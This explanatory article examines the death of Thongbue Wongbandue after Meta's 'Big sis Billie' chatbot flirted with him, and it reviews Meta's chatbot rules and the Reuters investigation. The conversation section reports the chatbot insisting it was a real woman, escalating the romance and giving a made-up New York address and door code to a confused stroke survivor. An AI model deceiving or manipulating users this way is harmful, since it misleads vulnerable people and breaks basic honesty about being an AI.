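# The death of Thongbue Wongbandue and Meta's "Big sis Billie" chatbot

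## Meta's chatbot characters and the rules they followed, 2023 to early 2025

Thongbue Wongbandue was a 76-year-old former chef from Piscataway, New Jersey, who had never recovered his mental focus after a stroke. In March 2025 he set out for New York to meet "Big sis Billie", a chatbot on Facebook Messenger that had claimed to be a real woman and given him an address. He fell on his way to the train, and doctors pronounced him dead on 28 March. The case became public on 14 August 2025, when the news agency Reuters published *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025). The article told the family's story alongside details of an internal rulebook from Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The case drew attention because Meta had made the character itself, and because the rulebook, which also allowed romantic talk with children, put no limit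 on chatbots claiming to be human.

### How an AI character works

An AI character is a chatbot with a name, a picture and a personality, which people message as they would a friend. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. To make a character, a developer writes a description of who the character is and how it talks, perhaps with sample dialogue, and places it before the conversation. The user's message follows, and the model continues the text. According to *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), a well-trained model can be expected to reply as someone fitting the description would, because that is the most plausible continuation.

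Nothing in that procedure checks whether the reply is true. If the conversation reads like an exchange with a young woman who lives nearby, and the user asks where she lives, a plausible reply contains an address, even though the model has no home. The model produces declarations of love and assurances that the speaker is real in the same way.

The character can also change during a conversation. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* explains that the conversation extends or overwrites the short description the character starts from. The training text is full of stock plots, and a model can start to follow one of them; the paper's example is the rejected lover in a love triangle. A character introduced as an older sister could therefore become a love interest even if nobody had written that into its description. It is hard to say whether this happened with Billie, because Reuters did not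 report the wording of Meta's instructions for the character.

Two of Meta's other characters also made things up when journalists questioned them in January 2025. *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them* (Ma, 2025) collects the exchanges. "Grandpa Brian" had a biography as a retired Black entrepreneur, born in Harlem in 1938. The chatbot first told CNN that this biography came from a real man called Brian and 99 other people, then said it was entirely fictional. CNN asked Meta whether Brian's story was credible and got no answer. "Liv", a character presented as a Black queer mother, gave the Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah a breakdown of its development team by race and sex that included no Black members. The same character had told a white friend of Attiah's that it was Italian American. A better explanation than the headline's claim that the accounts turned on Meta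 is that the model produced the confessions interviewers pressed for.

A persona also makes a model less likely to disclose that it is an AI. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) measured this in sixteen models whose weights anyone can download, using four questions about the speaker's knowledge and expertise. Under neutral instructions, the models disclosed that they were AI in at least 99.8% of replies. Given a professional role to play, they did so in 36.2%. The rate varied widely by role, and on the first question it was 35.4% for a financial advisor and 3.8% for a neurosurgeon. Adding one sentence that told the model to answer honestly if asked about its true nature raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to be honest raised it only to 26.2%.

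These were professional roles, not companions, and the questions were about expertise, so the percentages do not apply to Billie. A developer probably does have some control over whether a companion chatbot makes the same admission. One specific line in the prompt made a large difference, though about a third of replies still left the admission out.

### Billie, from launch to leftover

Meta introduced its characters in September 2023 at Connect, its annual conference. Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023) announced 28 of them, "all with unique backstories", and explained that the company had hired celebrities to lend their faces to some of them because talking to the characters should feel like talking to familiar people. Tom Brady became Bru, a sports debater, and Snoop Dogg became a Dungeon Master. Kendall Jenner, the model and reality television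 star, became Billie, a "no-BS, ride-or-die companion". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained on stage that he expected people to want "a bunch of different AIs" for different purposes rather than one superintelligence that everyone would use, according to Tech Brew's *Meta AI cinematic universe* (2023).

In a separate post on the same day, Meta (2023) listed a Facebook and an Instagram profile for every character; Billie's account name was "yoursisbillie". Meta's staff ran these public pages, including the pictures, while the AI wrote the replies to private messages.

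Some people misread the arrangement early on. Elizabeth Adams, a child psychiatrist who runs a start-up that makes an AI reading coach, asked her nine-year-old daughter why Kendall Jenner's character was named Billie. The girl guessed that Jenner was famous and did not want people to know it was her. Fortune (2023) published the anecdote that November, less than two months after the launch. This is only one child's remark, but she noticed that the name and the face did not match and still took the character to be Jenner.

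The celebrity versions lasted less than a year. Business Insider's *Meta scraps celebrity AI chatbots after less than a year* (2024) reported that by 1 August 2024 Meta had dropped them and moved its effort to AI Studio, a tool that lets users build their own chatbots. Meta had reportedly paid some of the stars as much as $5 million. The celebrity profile pages had attracted few followers. TechRadar's *Meta's celebrity AI avatars go from celeb status to no-shows*, relying on the technology news site The Information, reported that the pages were gone but users could still chat with the characters in some Meta apps. The characters had new pictures, and Bru's showed an AI-generated man in a football jersey. Digital Trends reported the same.

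Meta also dropped the original Billie, but Horwitz reported that it kept a variant on Messenger under the name "Big sis Billie", replacing Jenner's image with a stylised picture of a different dark-haired woman. The opening line was identical: "Hey! I'm Billie, your older sister and confidante", followed by an offer to help with any problem. Users create most of the thousands of chatbots on Meta's platforms from a Meta template, but Meta created Billie itself.

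Around the new year of 2025, a Meta executive, Connor Hayes, told the Financial Times that the company expected AI characters to exist on its platforms much as ordinary accounts do. Curious users then found the profiles from 2023. Those that remained had posted nothing since April 2024, though their chat function still worked, according to 404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook*. A Meta spokesperson, Liz Sweeney, told the outlet that 15 of the 28 accounts were already gone, a figure repeated in Slashdot's post of the same title. Amid ridicule, Meta removed the rest, citing a bug that stopped people from blocking them.

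Several outlets took this to mean that Meta had removed all the characters. BOOM, an Indian news site, reported that Meta had deleted all 28 profiles, including the celebrity ones. *Meta switches off AI characters*, from heise online, named Billie among the bots that users could no longer reach. But less than three months later, Wongbandue was exchanging messages with Big sis Billie.

The two-part design resolves most of the conflict. Sweeney said Meta had deleted "accounts" in January 2025, meaning the public profiles. A message character could remain available after its profile was deleted, and reports from the summer of 2024 show that several did. On this reading, BOOM was right about the profiles, and heise online was wrong to conclude that every chatbot behind them had gone. The heise online article also counts Billie among the characters without a celebrity sponsor, which suggests some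 confusion over which Billie it meant. This reading is an inference, because no report gives the date on which the character became "Big sis Billie" or establishes that it was continuously available from mid-2024 to March 2025. Meta may have taken it down in January and put it back.

### Why Meta wanted companions

Zuckerberg publicly argued for such characters in April 2025, a few weeks after Wongbandue's death and months before the press reported it. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the average American has fewer than three friends, while people want something like 15. He thought AI companions would probably not replace in-person friendships, but he said people had less connection than they wanted. He expected the "stigma" around virtual friends and partners to fade once society found the words to explain their value.

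Patel had asked how to keep such relationships healthy. Zuckerberg answered that companies should keep asking that question, but that ruling things out in advance often destroys value. He argued that people are smart and know what is good for them, and that when someone values a habit an observer thinks is bad, the person with the habit is usually right. He acknowledged that something bad occasionally happens in a product and said good design should minimise it.

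The argument has some force for an adult who knowingly chats with a machine for company. But it depends on users judging what the chatbot is worth, and a user who believes it is a real woman is judging the worth of talking to a person. Patel's objection was milder. He doubted that TikTok users would say they were happy with the time they spend on it.

Inside the company, Zuckerberg had reportedly been more impatient. Two anonymous sources familiar with the meetings told Horwitz that in 2024 he scolded the managers of Meta's generative AI products for rolling out digital companions too cautiously, and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment. The sources' account is consistent with internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general obtained in a lawsuit against Meta, which Reuters described in *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking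 chatbots for minors* (2026). According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, Zuckerberg wanted the company to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, asked in an email whether sexual interaction was really what the company wanted its companions "to be known for".

According to the same messages, Zuckerberg did want to bar explicit talk with at least the younger teenagers, and romance between adults and characters presented as under 18. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone pointed to those passages and accused the state of cherry-picking. The cited documents are colleagues' reports of Zuckerberg's views, not his own writing, and the dispute in them is mainly about sex and minors. The messages that Reuters quoted do not discuss whether a chatbot should be allowed to pass itself off as a person.

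In late April 2025, before Wongbandue's story reached the press, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots slipped too easily into sexual conversation, including with children, and that employees in several departments had raised concerns. Nusca (2025) noted in *Meta's AI chatbots were happy to make things sexual* that Meta then changed the chatbots' behaviour.

Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, saw a commercial motive in the design. She told Horwitz that the surest way to keep people using a product is to prey on their wish "to be seen, to be validated, to be affirmed". She also objected to Meta putting the chatbots in the direct-message inbox, arguing that users have learned to treat it as a personal space, so a character that appears there seems more human.

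### The Content Risk Standards

Meta's written rules for its chatbots were in an internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Reuters reviewed a copy, and Meta confirmed its authenticity. A companion article by Horwitz, which The Pulitzer Prizes reprint among his winning work, gives the fullest account of its contents. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Employees and contractors used them to decide which replies to treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots.

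In the standards, "acceptable" meant only that a reply broke no rule, however poor the answer. According to the document, they did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" replies.

Meta's standards allowed its chatbots to give false information. One reply listed as acceptable described healing crystals as the typical treatment for advanced colon cancer. The standards acknowledged that this was wrong but allowed it because there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". They also barred definitive medical, legal or financial advice in phrases such as "I recommend", so the two rules restricted the wording of a statement more closely than its accuracy. Chats did open with a notice that information might be inaccurate.

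The standards also allowed romantic roleplay with adults and romantic or sensual conversation with minors, on products open to anyone aged 13 or over. They prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta removed the permission for minors after Reuters asked about it in August 2025. Horwitz concluded from the document, and from interviews with people who knew the training process, that Meta's policies treated romantic overtures as a feature of the product.

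Horwitz found no restriction in the document on chatbots telling users that they were real people or proposing to meet in person. The gap is odd because the rules were otherwise so detailed. One, for instance, allowed a chatbot to deflect a request for a topless picture of Taylor Swift by producing one of her holding an enormous fish.

According to a summary printed above one version of the Reuters story, Meta's guidelines "allow bots to claim they're real". That is fair if "allow" means "do not forbid". The guidelines explicitly approved romantic roleplay, but their 200 pages had no rule about claiming to be human or inviting a user to visit, so a contractor checking a reply in which Billie claimed to be a real woman would have found nothing against it. No passage that Reuters published instructed a chatbot to do any of these things. The push towards flirtation must have come from somewhere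 else, whether from Billie's own instructions, from training that rewarded engaging replies, or from the model's tendency to follow a familiar plot. Current and former employees who had worked on the chatbots told Horwitz that the policies reflected an emphasis on boosting engagement.

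## The conversation, the journey and the death, March 2025

Wongbandue had his stroke in 2017, on his 68th birthday. He recovered physically, but his family told Horwitz that he could no longer work as a chef or even cook at home. He had always said he would never retire, but the stroke forced him to. After that, he saw few people apart from his wife, Linda, and their son and daughter. He socialized mainly on Facebook, often staying up late to message friends in Thailand, the country he had emigrated from.

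By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion, and he had recently got lost walking in his own neighbourhood. Linda booked him a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away, so he had no diagnosis in March.

### The conversation with Billie

It is unclear how Wongbandue came across Big sis Billie. His first message to it on Messenger was the letter "T", apparently a typo. The character replied, and his daughter Julie told Horwitz that from then on every message from it was "incredibly flirty" and ended in heart emojis. The chatbot started the flirting, but Wongbandue sent the first message, so IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?* is wrong that the chatbot initiated the exchange.

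The whole transcript is about a thousand words long. Horwitz's article quotes the main messages without dating them, so the conversation may have taken one evening or several weeks.

At first Wongbandue took the character at its word and addressed it as his sister. He told it to come and see him in the United States and promised "a wonderful time that you will never forget". Horwitz said on the podcast 7am, in *‘Meta AI killed my relative’* (2026), that Wongbandue seemed to think the character lived overseas. That would have been a natural assumption, since most of the people he corresponded with late at night lived overseas.

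Wongbandue was the first to mention a visit, but he meant a visit from a sister. The chatbot replied that he was making it blush and asked whether he had "a sisterly sleepover" in mind or was hinting at something more. This is the first romantic suggestion in the messages Horwitz quoted. Wongbandue never asked for romantic roleplay or brought up physical intimacy. As Horwitz told Hendrix (2025) in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, only the chatbot directly pushed physical romance.

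Wongbandue's replies were often garbled. He wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused, and that he liked Billie. The chatbot kept flirting after that, though a person would have had good reason to stop.

He then wrote that Billie was sweet and that he was not going to die before they met. The chatbot replied that it had feelings for him "beyond just sisterly love". This seems to have unsettled him, and he suggested that they "wait and see" and meet first.

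In that message he slowed the romance down, but he also assumed there was someone to meet. The chatbot responded to the idea of meeting by asking whether it should travel to New Jersey "THIS WEEKEND". This suggested a date for a meeting that he had until then only vaguely hoped for.

Wongbandue declined the offer and suggested that he could visit Billie instead. The trip was therefore his idea, though he suggested it on the basis of false information. The chatbot's next message made the trip sound easy, claiming to be a 20-minute drive away, just across the river from New Jersey, and offering to leave its apartment door unlocked.

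"Billie are you kidding me", he wrote, adding that he was going to have a heart attack. He then asked several times whether Billie was real. The chatbot answered: "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" On 7am, Horwitz recalled the chatbot answering that it was one hundred percent real and in love with Wongbandue.

In the order Horwitz gives, Wongbandue only then asked where the chatbot lived. It gave its address as 123 Main Street, Apartment 404, NYC, with the door code BILLIE4U, and asked whether it should expect a kiss when he arrived. 123 Main Street is a common sample address on American forms.

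### What the screen showed

The chat had a notice at the top: "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." The chatbot's first few messages pushed it off the screen. After that, the only AI label Horwitz describes was "AI" in small type beneath Billie's name.

A blue check mark appeared next to the profile picture throughout. Meta says the mark is meant to signal that a profile is authentic. It was accurate in the narrow sense that this was Meta's own Billie and not an imitation, but someone wondering whether Billie was a real woman would probably take it to mean that she was.

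The family's reaction is some evidence that the small "AI" label was little help to anyone who didn't already know that a contact in an inbox could be a machine. When they opened Messenger on his phone the day after his fall, Billie's messages were at the top of the inbox, just above his chats with relatives and friends. Linda asked who this was. Julie told her it was an AI, and Linda answered, "It's a what?" Linda was a retired hospital nurse, and nobody has suggested that her judgement was impaired.

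Some researchers doubt that such notices protect people. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius warns against assuming that mandatory reminders will do much for "users who knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation". She and her co-author, who made the argument in a February 2026 opinion paper, also fear that reminders could deepen the distress of people who are already isolated. That risk might have applied to Wongbandue, but he had not knowingly sought out a chatbot, so a clear reminder would have told him something he did not know. He asked the chatbot for that information himself, and its answer contradicted the label under its name.

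Some reports name the wrong service for the conversation. Dupré, in *Man Falls in Love With an AI Chatbot*, wrote that it took place over Instagram messages. Horwitz, who had the transcript from the family, places it on Facebook Messenger, as does The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm*. The Decoder also shows a picture of the character's old Instagram profile, "yoursisbillie", which may explain the mix-up. A caption there says the profile was removed after the incident, but Meta had removed the last of the 2023 profiles in January 2025, so this one was probably gone before Wongbandue set out.

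### 25 to 28 March

On the morning of Tuesday 25 March, Linda found her husband packing to visit a friend in New York. He had not lived there for decades, and she told him he no longer knew anyone in the city. He brushed off her questions about who the friend was. She suspected someone was luring him there to rob him.

The family spent the day trying to keep him at home. Linda put him on the phone with Julie, who could not talk him out of going either. Linda also asked him to help with an errand to the hardware store, got him chatting with neighbours who were putting new siding on their house, and finally hid his phone. He still insisted that he had to get to the station straight away.

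It is hard to tell from the messages Horwitz quoted where that urgency came from. None of them sets a time for Wongbandue's visit. The chatbot had mentioned the weekend, but for a trip to see him. Either he and the chatbot agreed on a time in messages Horwitz did not quote, or he decided himself that it had to be that day.

By early evening Wongbandue's son had called the police. The officers told Linda they could not stop Wongbandue from leaving. The most they could do was persuade him to carry an AirTag, an Apple tracking device, in his jacket pocket.

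New Jersey law suggests that they were probably right. Under the statute printed by FindLaw, officers must take a person to a mental health screening service if their observations give them reasonable cause to believe that the person needs involuntary commitment. The definitions, reprinted in the New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 6152* (2025), a bill to amend them, require a mental illness that makes the person dangerous to themselves, to others or to property. People are dangerous to themselves if they have threatened or attempted suicide or serious bodily harm, or if they are so unable to obtain food, essential medical care or shelter that serious harm is probable. Someone who can meet those needs with the help of willing people nearby does not qualify on that second ground. The law also excludes "organic brain syndrome", an older term for mental decline with a physical cause, unless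 it severely impairs judgement or the ability to recognise reality.

Wongbandue had a home, a family looking after him and no dementia diagnosis. He was determined to visit a friend, which is not in itself a sign of illness. The officers had no way of knowing that the friend was a chatbot. The police department did not answer Horwitz's questions, so what the officers considered is unknown.

At 8:45 p.m. Wongbandue set off for the station at a jog, pulling a roller bag, while his family tracked his AirTag. It moved about two miles and stopped beside a Rutgers University parking lot in New Brunswick shortly after 9:15. Linda was about to fetch him by car when the AirTag's location jumped to the emergency room of Robert Wood Johnson University Hospital, where she had worked until she retired.

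He had fallen and injured his head and neck, and he was not breathing when the ambulance arrived. Doctors restored his pulse 15 minutes later, but his brain had gone without oxygen for too long. He stayed on life support while they established that he was brain dead, and the family then decided to withdraw it. Doctors pronounced him dead on 28 March. The death certificate gives the cause as "blunt force injuries of the neck". Dupré mistakenly gives the date of his death as the day he left home.

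The family held a Buddhist memorial service in May. They later gave Horwitz the transcript, saying they wanted to warn people about exposing vulnerable users to manipulative AI companions.

### Did the chatbot cause his death?

Horwitz recalled on the podcast 7am that the relative who first contacted him wrote something like "Meta AI killed my relative". That claim can be true in any sense only if the chatbot's messages made Wongbandue set out and setting out led to his fall.

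There is strong evidence that the messages made him set out. He told Linda he was going to see a friend in New York, where she knew of nobody he could visit. His call history and texts pointed to no other friend, but his Messenger inbox contained an invitation to a New York apartment, with an address and a door code. He packed a suitcase and kept to the same destination all day while his family argued against it, which is very different from losing his way on a walk, as he had already done close to home. His confusion might still have sent him out on some other night.

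Julie told Horwitz that she did not mind the chatbot telling her father what he wanted to hear, "but why did it have to lie?" She thought that if it had not answered "I am real", he would probably not have believed that a woman in New York was waiting for him.

The order of the messages supports her. Wongbandue hesitated twice, first asking to wait and then declining a weekend visit. He asked for an address only after he had asked whether the chatbot was real and it had assured him that it was. His question shows that he had some doubt, and a truthful answer would have come when he was looking for one.

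An honest answer might not have stopped him from going. He had wanted to meet Billie from the start. He asked whether she was real straight after writing "are you kidding me", so he may have been asking whether the invitation was serious, not whether she was a machine. An honest reply would have settled either question, but he was confused and might not have understood it, or might have forgotten it by the next day. The invented address probably mattered about as much as the claim to be human, because without it he would have had nowhere in particular to go, even if the chatbot had kept insisting that it was real.

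Linda objected instead to the romance. She could see the point of a digital companion for people her age, many of whom suffer from depression, but asked, "what right do they have to put that in social media?" Removing only the romance might not have kept her husband at home. He was already inviting Billie to visit when he still thought of it as a sister, and a sister who claimed to be real and gave an address could also have drawn him to New York. On this point the transcript fits Julie's explanation better than Linda's, although the flirting clearly made the invitation more intense.

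The link between the journey and the fall is weaker, because Horwitz does not report what made him fall. The Daily Beast's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured to Meeting* says he tripped, but Horwitz's article does not. The death certificate names the injury without explaining the accident. He was hurrying in the dark with a suitcase, but a man of his age could also have fallen on an ordinary errand.

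Horwitz told Hendrix that the death "unquestionably" involved a lot of bad luck. He added that a product offered to three billion people will produce a few tragedies, and Linda told Horwitz she could not believe she was the only one in this situation. The general danger was plain, although nobody could have predicted this particular accident. The chatbot had encouraged a man who described himself as confused to travel to a city he no longer knew and look for an apartment that did not exist. If he had caught his train, he would have arrived in Manhattan late at night with a made-up address.

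That nobody else stopped him does little to weaken the case against the chatbot. His wife, daughter, son and at least two police officers tried to keep him at home or make the trip safer. The chatbot's invitation is the only thing known to have encouraged him to go. But his family did not know about Billie until the next day, so nobody could tell him what Julie saw as soon as she opened the chat.

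Two public catalogues of AI failures describe the link between the chatbot and the death differently. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1180* (2025) is headed "Linked to User's Fatal Fall". According to its description, the family's account and the transcripts reportedly suggest that the chatbot's outputs "contributed to his decision to travel", which allegedly resulted in the fall. That wording separates the decision from the accident, as the evidence requires. The description is too cautious in calling Billie a "purported" Meta chatbot, since Meta has never disputed that the character was its own. An automatic classification files the case under "overreliance and unsafe use" and marks the harm as unintentional. "Overreliance" fits the case poorly, because Wongbandue asked whether Billie was real and the chatbot falsely answered that she was.

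The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor. Its entry, *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot*, goes further, stating that the chatbot "directly contributed to the man's death" and that the death was "a direct consequence" of its outputs. The page labels this text as AI-generated and warns that it does not represent the organisation's official views.

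The monitor's notes on individual news articles are inconsistent. The note on NDTV's report describes the chatbot as causing the harm "indirectly", while the note on NJ.com's describes its involvement as clearly causal and rules out an indirect link. According to another note, Meta denies direct causation, but Horwitz reported only that Meta declined to comment on the death. "Indirectly" is more accurate, because the chatbot gave Wongbandue a false reason to go out that night, but he died from an accident on the way that nobody has explained.

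## The Reuters investigation and Meta's response, August 2025 to 2026

### How Horwitz reported the story

Jeff Horwitz had covered Meta for six years and worked at Reuters for less than two months when his two stories appeared on 14 August 2025. He told Hendrix that he had begun his project on chatbots and children at his previous employer, the Wall Street Journal. He learned of Wongbandue from a member of the extended family. According to InDaily's *How a grandfather died after a flirty Meta AI chatbot’s invite* (2025), the relative emailed him, and the accusation intrigued Horwitz more than it surprised him because he had already written a book about Facebook's scandals.

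The family then gave him the chat transcript, and he interviewed Linda and Julie separately. The transcript is the strongest evidence because it records what the chatbot wrote, and Meta has not disputed it in its published replies. The account of 25 March relies more on the family's memory.

Horwitz has not said publicly who gave him the Content Risk Standards. When Hendrix asked where the document came from, Horwitz explained only what Meta used it for. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, so its source matters less.

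Horwitz also interviewed current and former employees who had worked on the chatbots. He went further on the podcast 7am than in print, saying employees had told him that Meta intentionally designed the capacity for romance into the base model underlying all its characters. If they were right, Billie could have flirted with Wongbandue even if its own description didn't mention romance. The sources are anonymous and Horwitz was paraphrasing them, but their account would explain why other Meta characters behaved the same way. He was less sure why Billie still existed, calling it an almost "vestigial" product and doubting that everyone at Meta understood why the company had kept it.

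Horwitz and his colleague Engen Tham won the 2026 Pulitzer Prize for beat reporting for six articles on Meta, including these two stories, which Horwitz wrote alone. The other four are about fraudulent advertising on Meta's platforms.

### The test chats

Four months after Wongbandue's death, a Reuters reporter, presumably Horwitz himself, talked with Billie and other Meta characters. The chatbots moved from small talk to probing questions about the reporter's love life, and routinely offered themselves as love interests unless he firmly turned them down. They often suggested meeting in person without prompting, and assured him they were real people.

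Billie invited the reporter on a date at Blu33, a rooftop bar near Penn Station in Manhattan, and promised good views of the Hudson River. The bar is real, unlike the apartment at 123 Main Street, and trains from New Brunswick stop at Penn Station, so a man in Wongbandue's position could have gone there.

The chats show that the chatbot repeated the behaviour, even without a confused user's garbled messages to prompt it, and that Meta had not fixed the problem by the summer of 2025. They do not show that Meta had ignored a warning, because no report gives the date when the company learned of the death.

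The test chats show little about how often this happened to ordinary users. Horwitz did not publish the number of chats, the number of characters he tried or the full exchanges, so there are no figures to support "often" and "routinely". His own replies also influence what the model writes next. Horwitz told Hendrix that it was hard to keep a chat from turning romantic without saying something like "I'm married, back off". Someone testing the product has a reason not to say that, and nobody outside Meta knows how many users do.

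Meta had already objected to similar tests by the Wall Street Journal, which reported on sexual conversations with Meta's chatbots. Meta called those tests manipulative and unrepresentative of how most people use AI companions, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The objection is reasonable as a point about how often such conversations happen, but it is a weaker defence of a chatbot that claims to be human, since the people most at risk from that claim are unlikely to be typical users. It also applies poorly to the Reuters chats if, as Horwitz reported, the characters proposed meetings unprompted.

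Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, provides some independent support for the pattern. It found that Meta's AI companions regularly misled teenagers with claims of "realness". This finding also comes from a product assessment, so it doesn't show how often such claims occur in ordinary use. Measuring that would require a random sample of real conversations, which Meta holds. The next best method would be to open several hundred new chats with Billie, ask the same questions in each and count how often it claims to be real, but no such count is public.

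### What Meta said, and what it left unanswered

Meta declined to comment on Wongbandue's death and did not address Reuters' questions about why it allowed chatbots to tell users they were real people or to start romantic conversations. Its only statement about Big sis Billie was that the character "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be Kendall Jenner". Jenner's representative declined to comment.

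That was an odd point to choose, because nothing in the published messages suggests that Wongbandue thought Billie was Jenner. But it matches a rule Meta already had. In 2024 a Business Insider reporter found a user-made chatbot that claimed to be the YouTube star MrBeast and insisted it was "the real deal". Meta removed it, and a spokesperson said company policy prohibited AIs that impersonate an individual without permission. The rule protects the person being impersonated. Once Billie no longer had Jenner's face, it wasn't impersonating any specific person, so it could tell a user that it was a real woman without breaking that rule.

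Meta spokesman Andy Stone confirmed that the Content Risk Standards document was authentic and said the company was revising it. He called the passages on romantic conversation with minors "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and said Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. He said such conversations should never have been allowed and acknowledged that Meta had enforced its ban on them inconsistently.

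Stone's explanation can be true only if Meta had both a policy that prohibited these conversations and a working document that permitted them. A large company could have both, but staff and contractors trained the models with the working document, so Horwitz said on 7am that the difference might be "academic". Meta's lawyers, policy staff and chief ethicist also approved the document, which makes the passages hard to explain as a drafting mistake.

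Meta had not changed the provisions most relevant to Wongbandue's case, which let chatbots give false information or engage in romantic roleplay with adults. Stone said other passages that Reuters had flagged were also unchanged, and Meta declined to provide the updated document.

### Lee and Douek's criticisms

The three AI design experts Reuters interviewed largely shared the family's concerns. One was Alison Lee, the former Meta researcher who saw a commercial motive in the chatbots' design. Lee now directs research and design at the Rithm Project, a non-profit that had recently published guidelines for social chatbots used by children. The guidelines caution against bots that pretend to be real people, claim a special connection with the user or initiate sexualised exchanges. Billie did the first two with Wongbandue, who was 76, and came close to the third when it talked of a sleepover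 and a kiss. Lee did not object to people of any age using a chatbot to get advice without judgement or to complain about their day.

The commercial motive Lee described was indirect. Horwitz noted on 7am that Meta's chatbots carried no advertisements at the time, and he told Hendrix it was still unclear how digital companions would make a lot of money. But they could keep people on the platform longer, which is how Meta's advertising business has grown. Lee left Meta shortly before it dissolved its Responsible AI unit in late 2023, so she is unlikely to have seen how the company turned the Jenner character into Big sis Billie.

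Her other criticism, that Meta had put chatbots among people's private messages, is more relevant to Wongbandue's case. Horwitz pointed out to Hendrix that users of Replika and Character.AI, two companion services, have to download a separate product and open an account. A user can tell from those steps that he is signing up for a chatbot. Wongbandue took neither step, and Billie's messages were in the same inbox as those from his friends in Thailand.

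Evelyn Douek, an assistant professor at Stanford Law School who studies how technology companies regulate speech, distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling material and one that produces it. "Legally we don't have the answers yet," she told Horwitz, but she thought the moral, ethical and technical difference was clear. She was responding to the Content Risk Standards, particularly a passage that allowed Meta's assistant to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The distinction applies more strongly to Billie, because Meta supplied both the character and the model that generated its messages.

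Meta already applied different rules to what users and chatbots could say, stricter for chatbots in some cases and looser in others. Horwitz told Hendrix he was fairly sure that a user could post a sexualised fan picture of Taylor Swift that Meta's assistant was forbidden to generate. But he was confident that Meta would not have let a human user say to a child what the standards let a chatbot say.

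Neither Lee nor Douek offered Reuters a specific remedy for adults. One contributor to Stanford Law School's *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* doubted that a one-line disclaimer would be enough, and wondered about compulsory training, run by a neutral third party, for anyone who wants to unlock a companion's romantic features. This would be a heavy burden for the many users who know they are talking to software, but Wongbandue would have had to complete the training before Billie could flirt with him.

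### Changes for teenagers

Meta's next announced changes applied to teenagers, not to adults such as the 76-year-old Wongbandue. On 29 August 2025 the company said it would train its chatbots to stop discussing self-harm, suicide and disordered eating with teenagers, and to avoid potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with them (Zeff, 2025, *Meta updates chatbot rules to avoid inappropriate topics with teen users*). Stephanie Otway, a Meta spokesperson, described these as interim changes. Meta also blocked teenagers' access to characters such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl", leaving them with ones focused on education and creativity (The Decoder, 2025, *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm*).

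Next, on 17 October, Instagram's head, Mosseri, and Meta's chief AI officer, Wang, announced parental controls in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025). Parents would be able to switch off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters, block particular characters and see which topics came up. Meta planned to start with Instagram in early 2026, in four English-speaking countries.

These controls would not have covered Wongbandue either. A similar tool could have told Linda that her husband was talking to an AI character, which she found out only after his fall. But offering it to the families of adults would be much harder to justify, because a wife has no general right to monitor her husband's messages, and Wongbandue had no diagnosis that might have supported an exception.

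On 23 January 2026 Meta went further and said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide in the coming weeks, until a new version was ready. The suspension applied to anyone who had given a teenager's date of birth, and to people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age-prediction software classified as teenagers. They could still use Meta's general AI assistant. *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters* (Oreskovic, 2026) noted that adults kept access to the characters. The suspension would therefore have affected Wongbandue only if the software had misclassified him as a teenager.

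Meta explained that it was building a better version of the characters and wanted the parental controls to apply to that version. It was also about to face two trials over harm to children. Oreskovic pointed to one in New Mexico, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution to another in Los Angeles, where TikTok and YouTube were co-defendants. The timing suggests that legal pressure played a part, but Meta has not said so. Meta last updated Mosseri and Wang's post in April 2026 but did not announce there that the characters had returned for teenagers.

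A later change applied to users of every age. In a 10 August 2026 update to its announcement of AI Studio, Meta (2024) said that people could no longer create or edit AI characters there because it was moving its effort to products built on a newer model, Muse Spark. Existing characters and chats would stay active and move to Meta's latest model infrastructure. The same change made before March 2025 would therefore not have removed a character already in Wongbandue's inbox.

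### Billie, the rules and the family as of December 2026

No public report establishes whether Big sis Billie is still available. The last documented conversations with it are the Reuters tests from the summer of 2025. Billie may still be active because Meta promised to keep existing characters active, but the update does not name Billie, and a notice about AI Studio may not apply to a character Meta built itself. Meta also takes down individual characters, including one called "Submissive Schoolgirl", which Horwitz said on 7am had been removed.

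It is also unknown whether Meta's internal rules now forbid chatbots from claiming to be human. None of the changes announced between August 2025 and August 2026 includes such a rule, and Meta has not published the revised Content Risk Standards. Horwitz said on *7am* that experts recommend this rule as one of several basic precautions, along with not letting chatbots suggest meetings in real life. Both precautions would protect adults as well as children without requiring Meta to know a user's age or health.

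There are no known reports of Wongbandue's family suing Meta, although they could have filed a lawsuit without press coverage. Horwitz's article mentions one other death, that of a 14-year-old boy in Florida. By August 2025, his mother had sued Character.AI, alleging that one of its chatbots caused his suicide.

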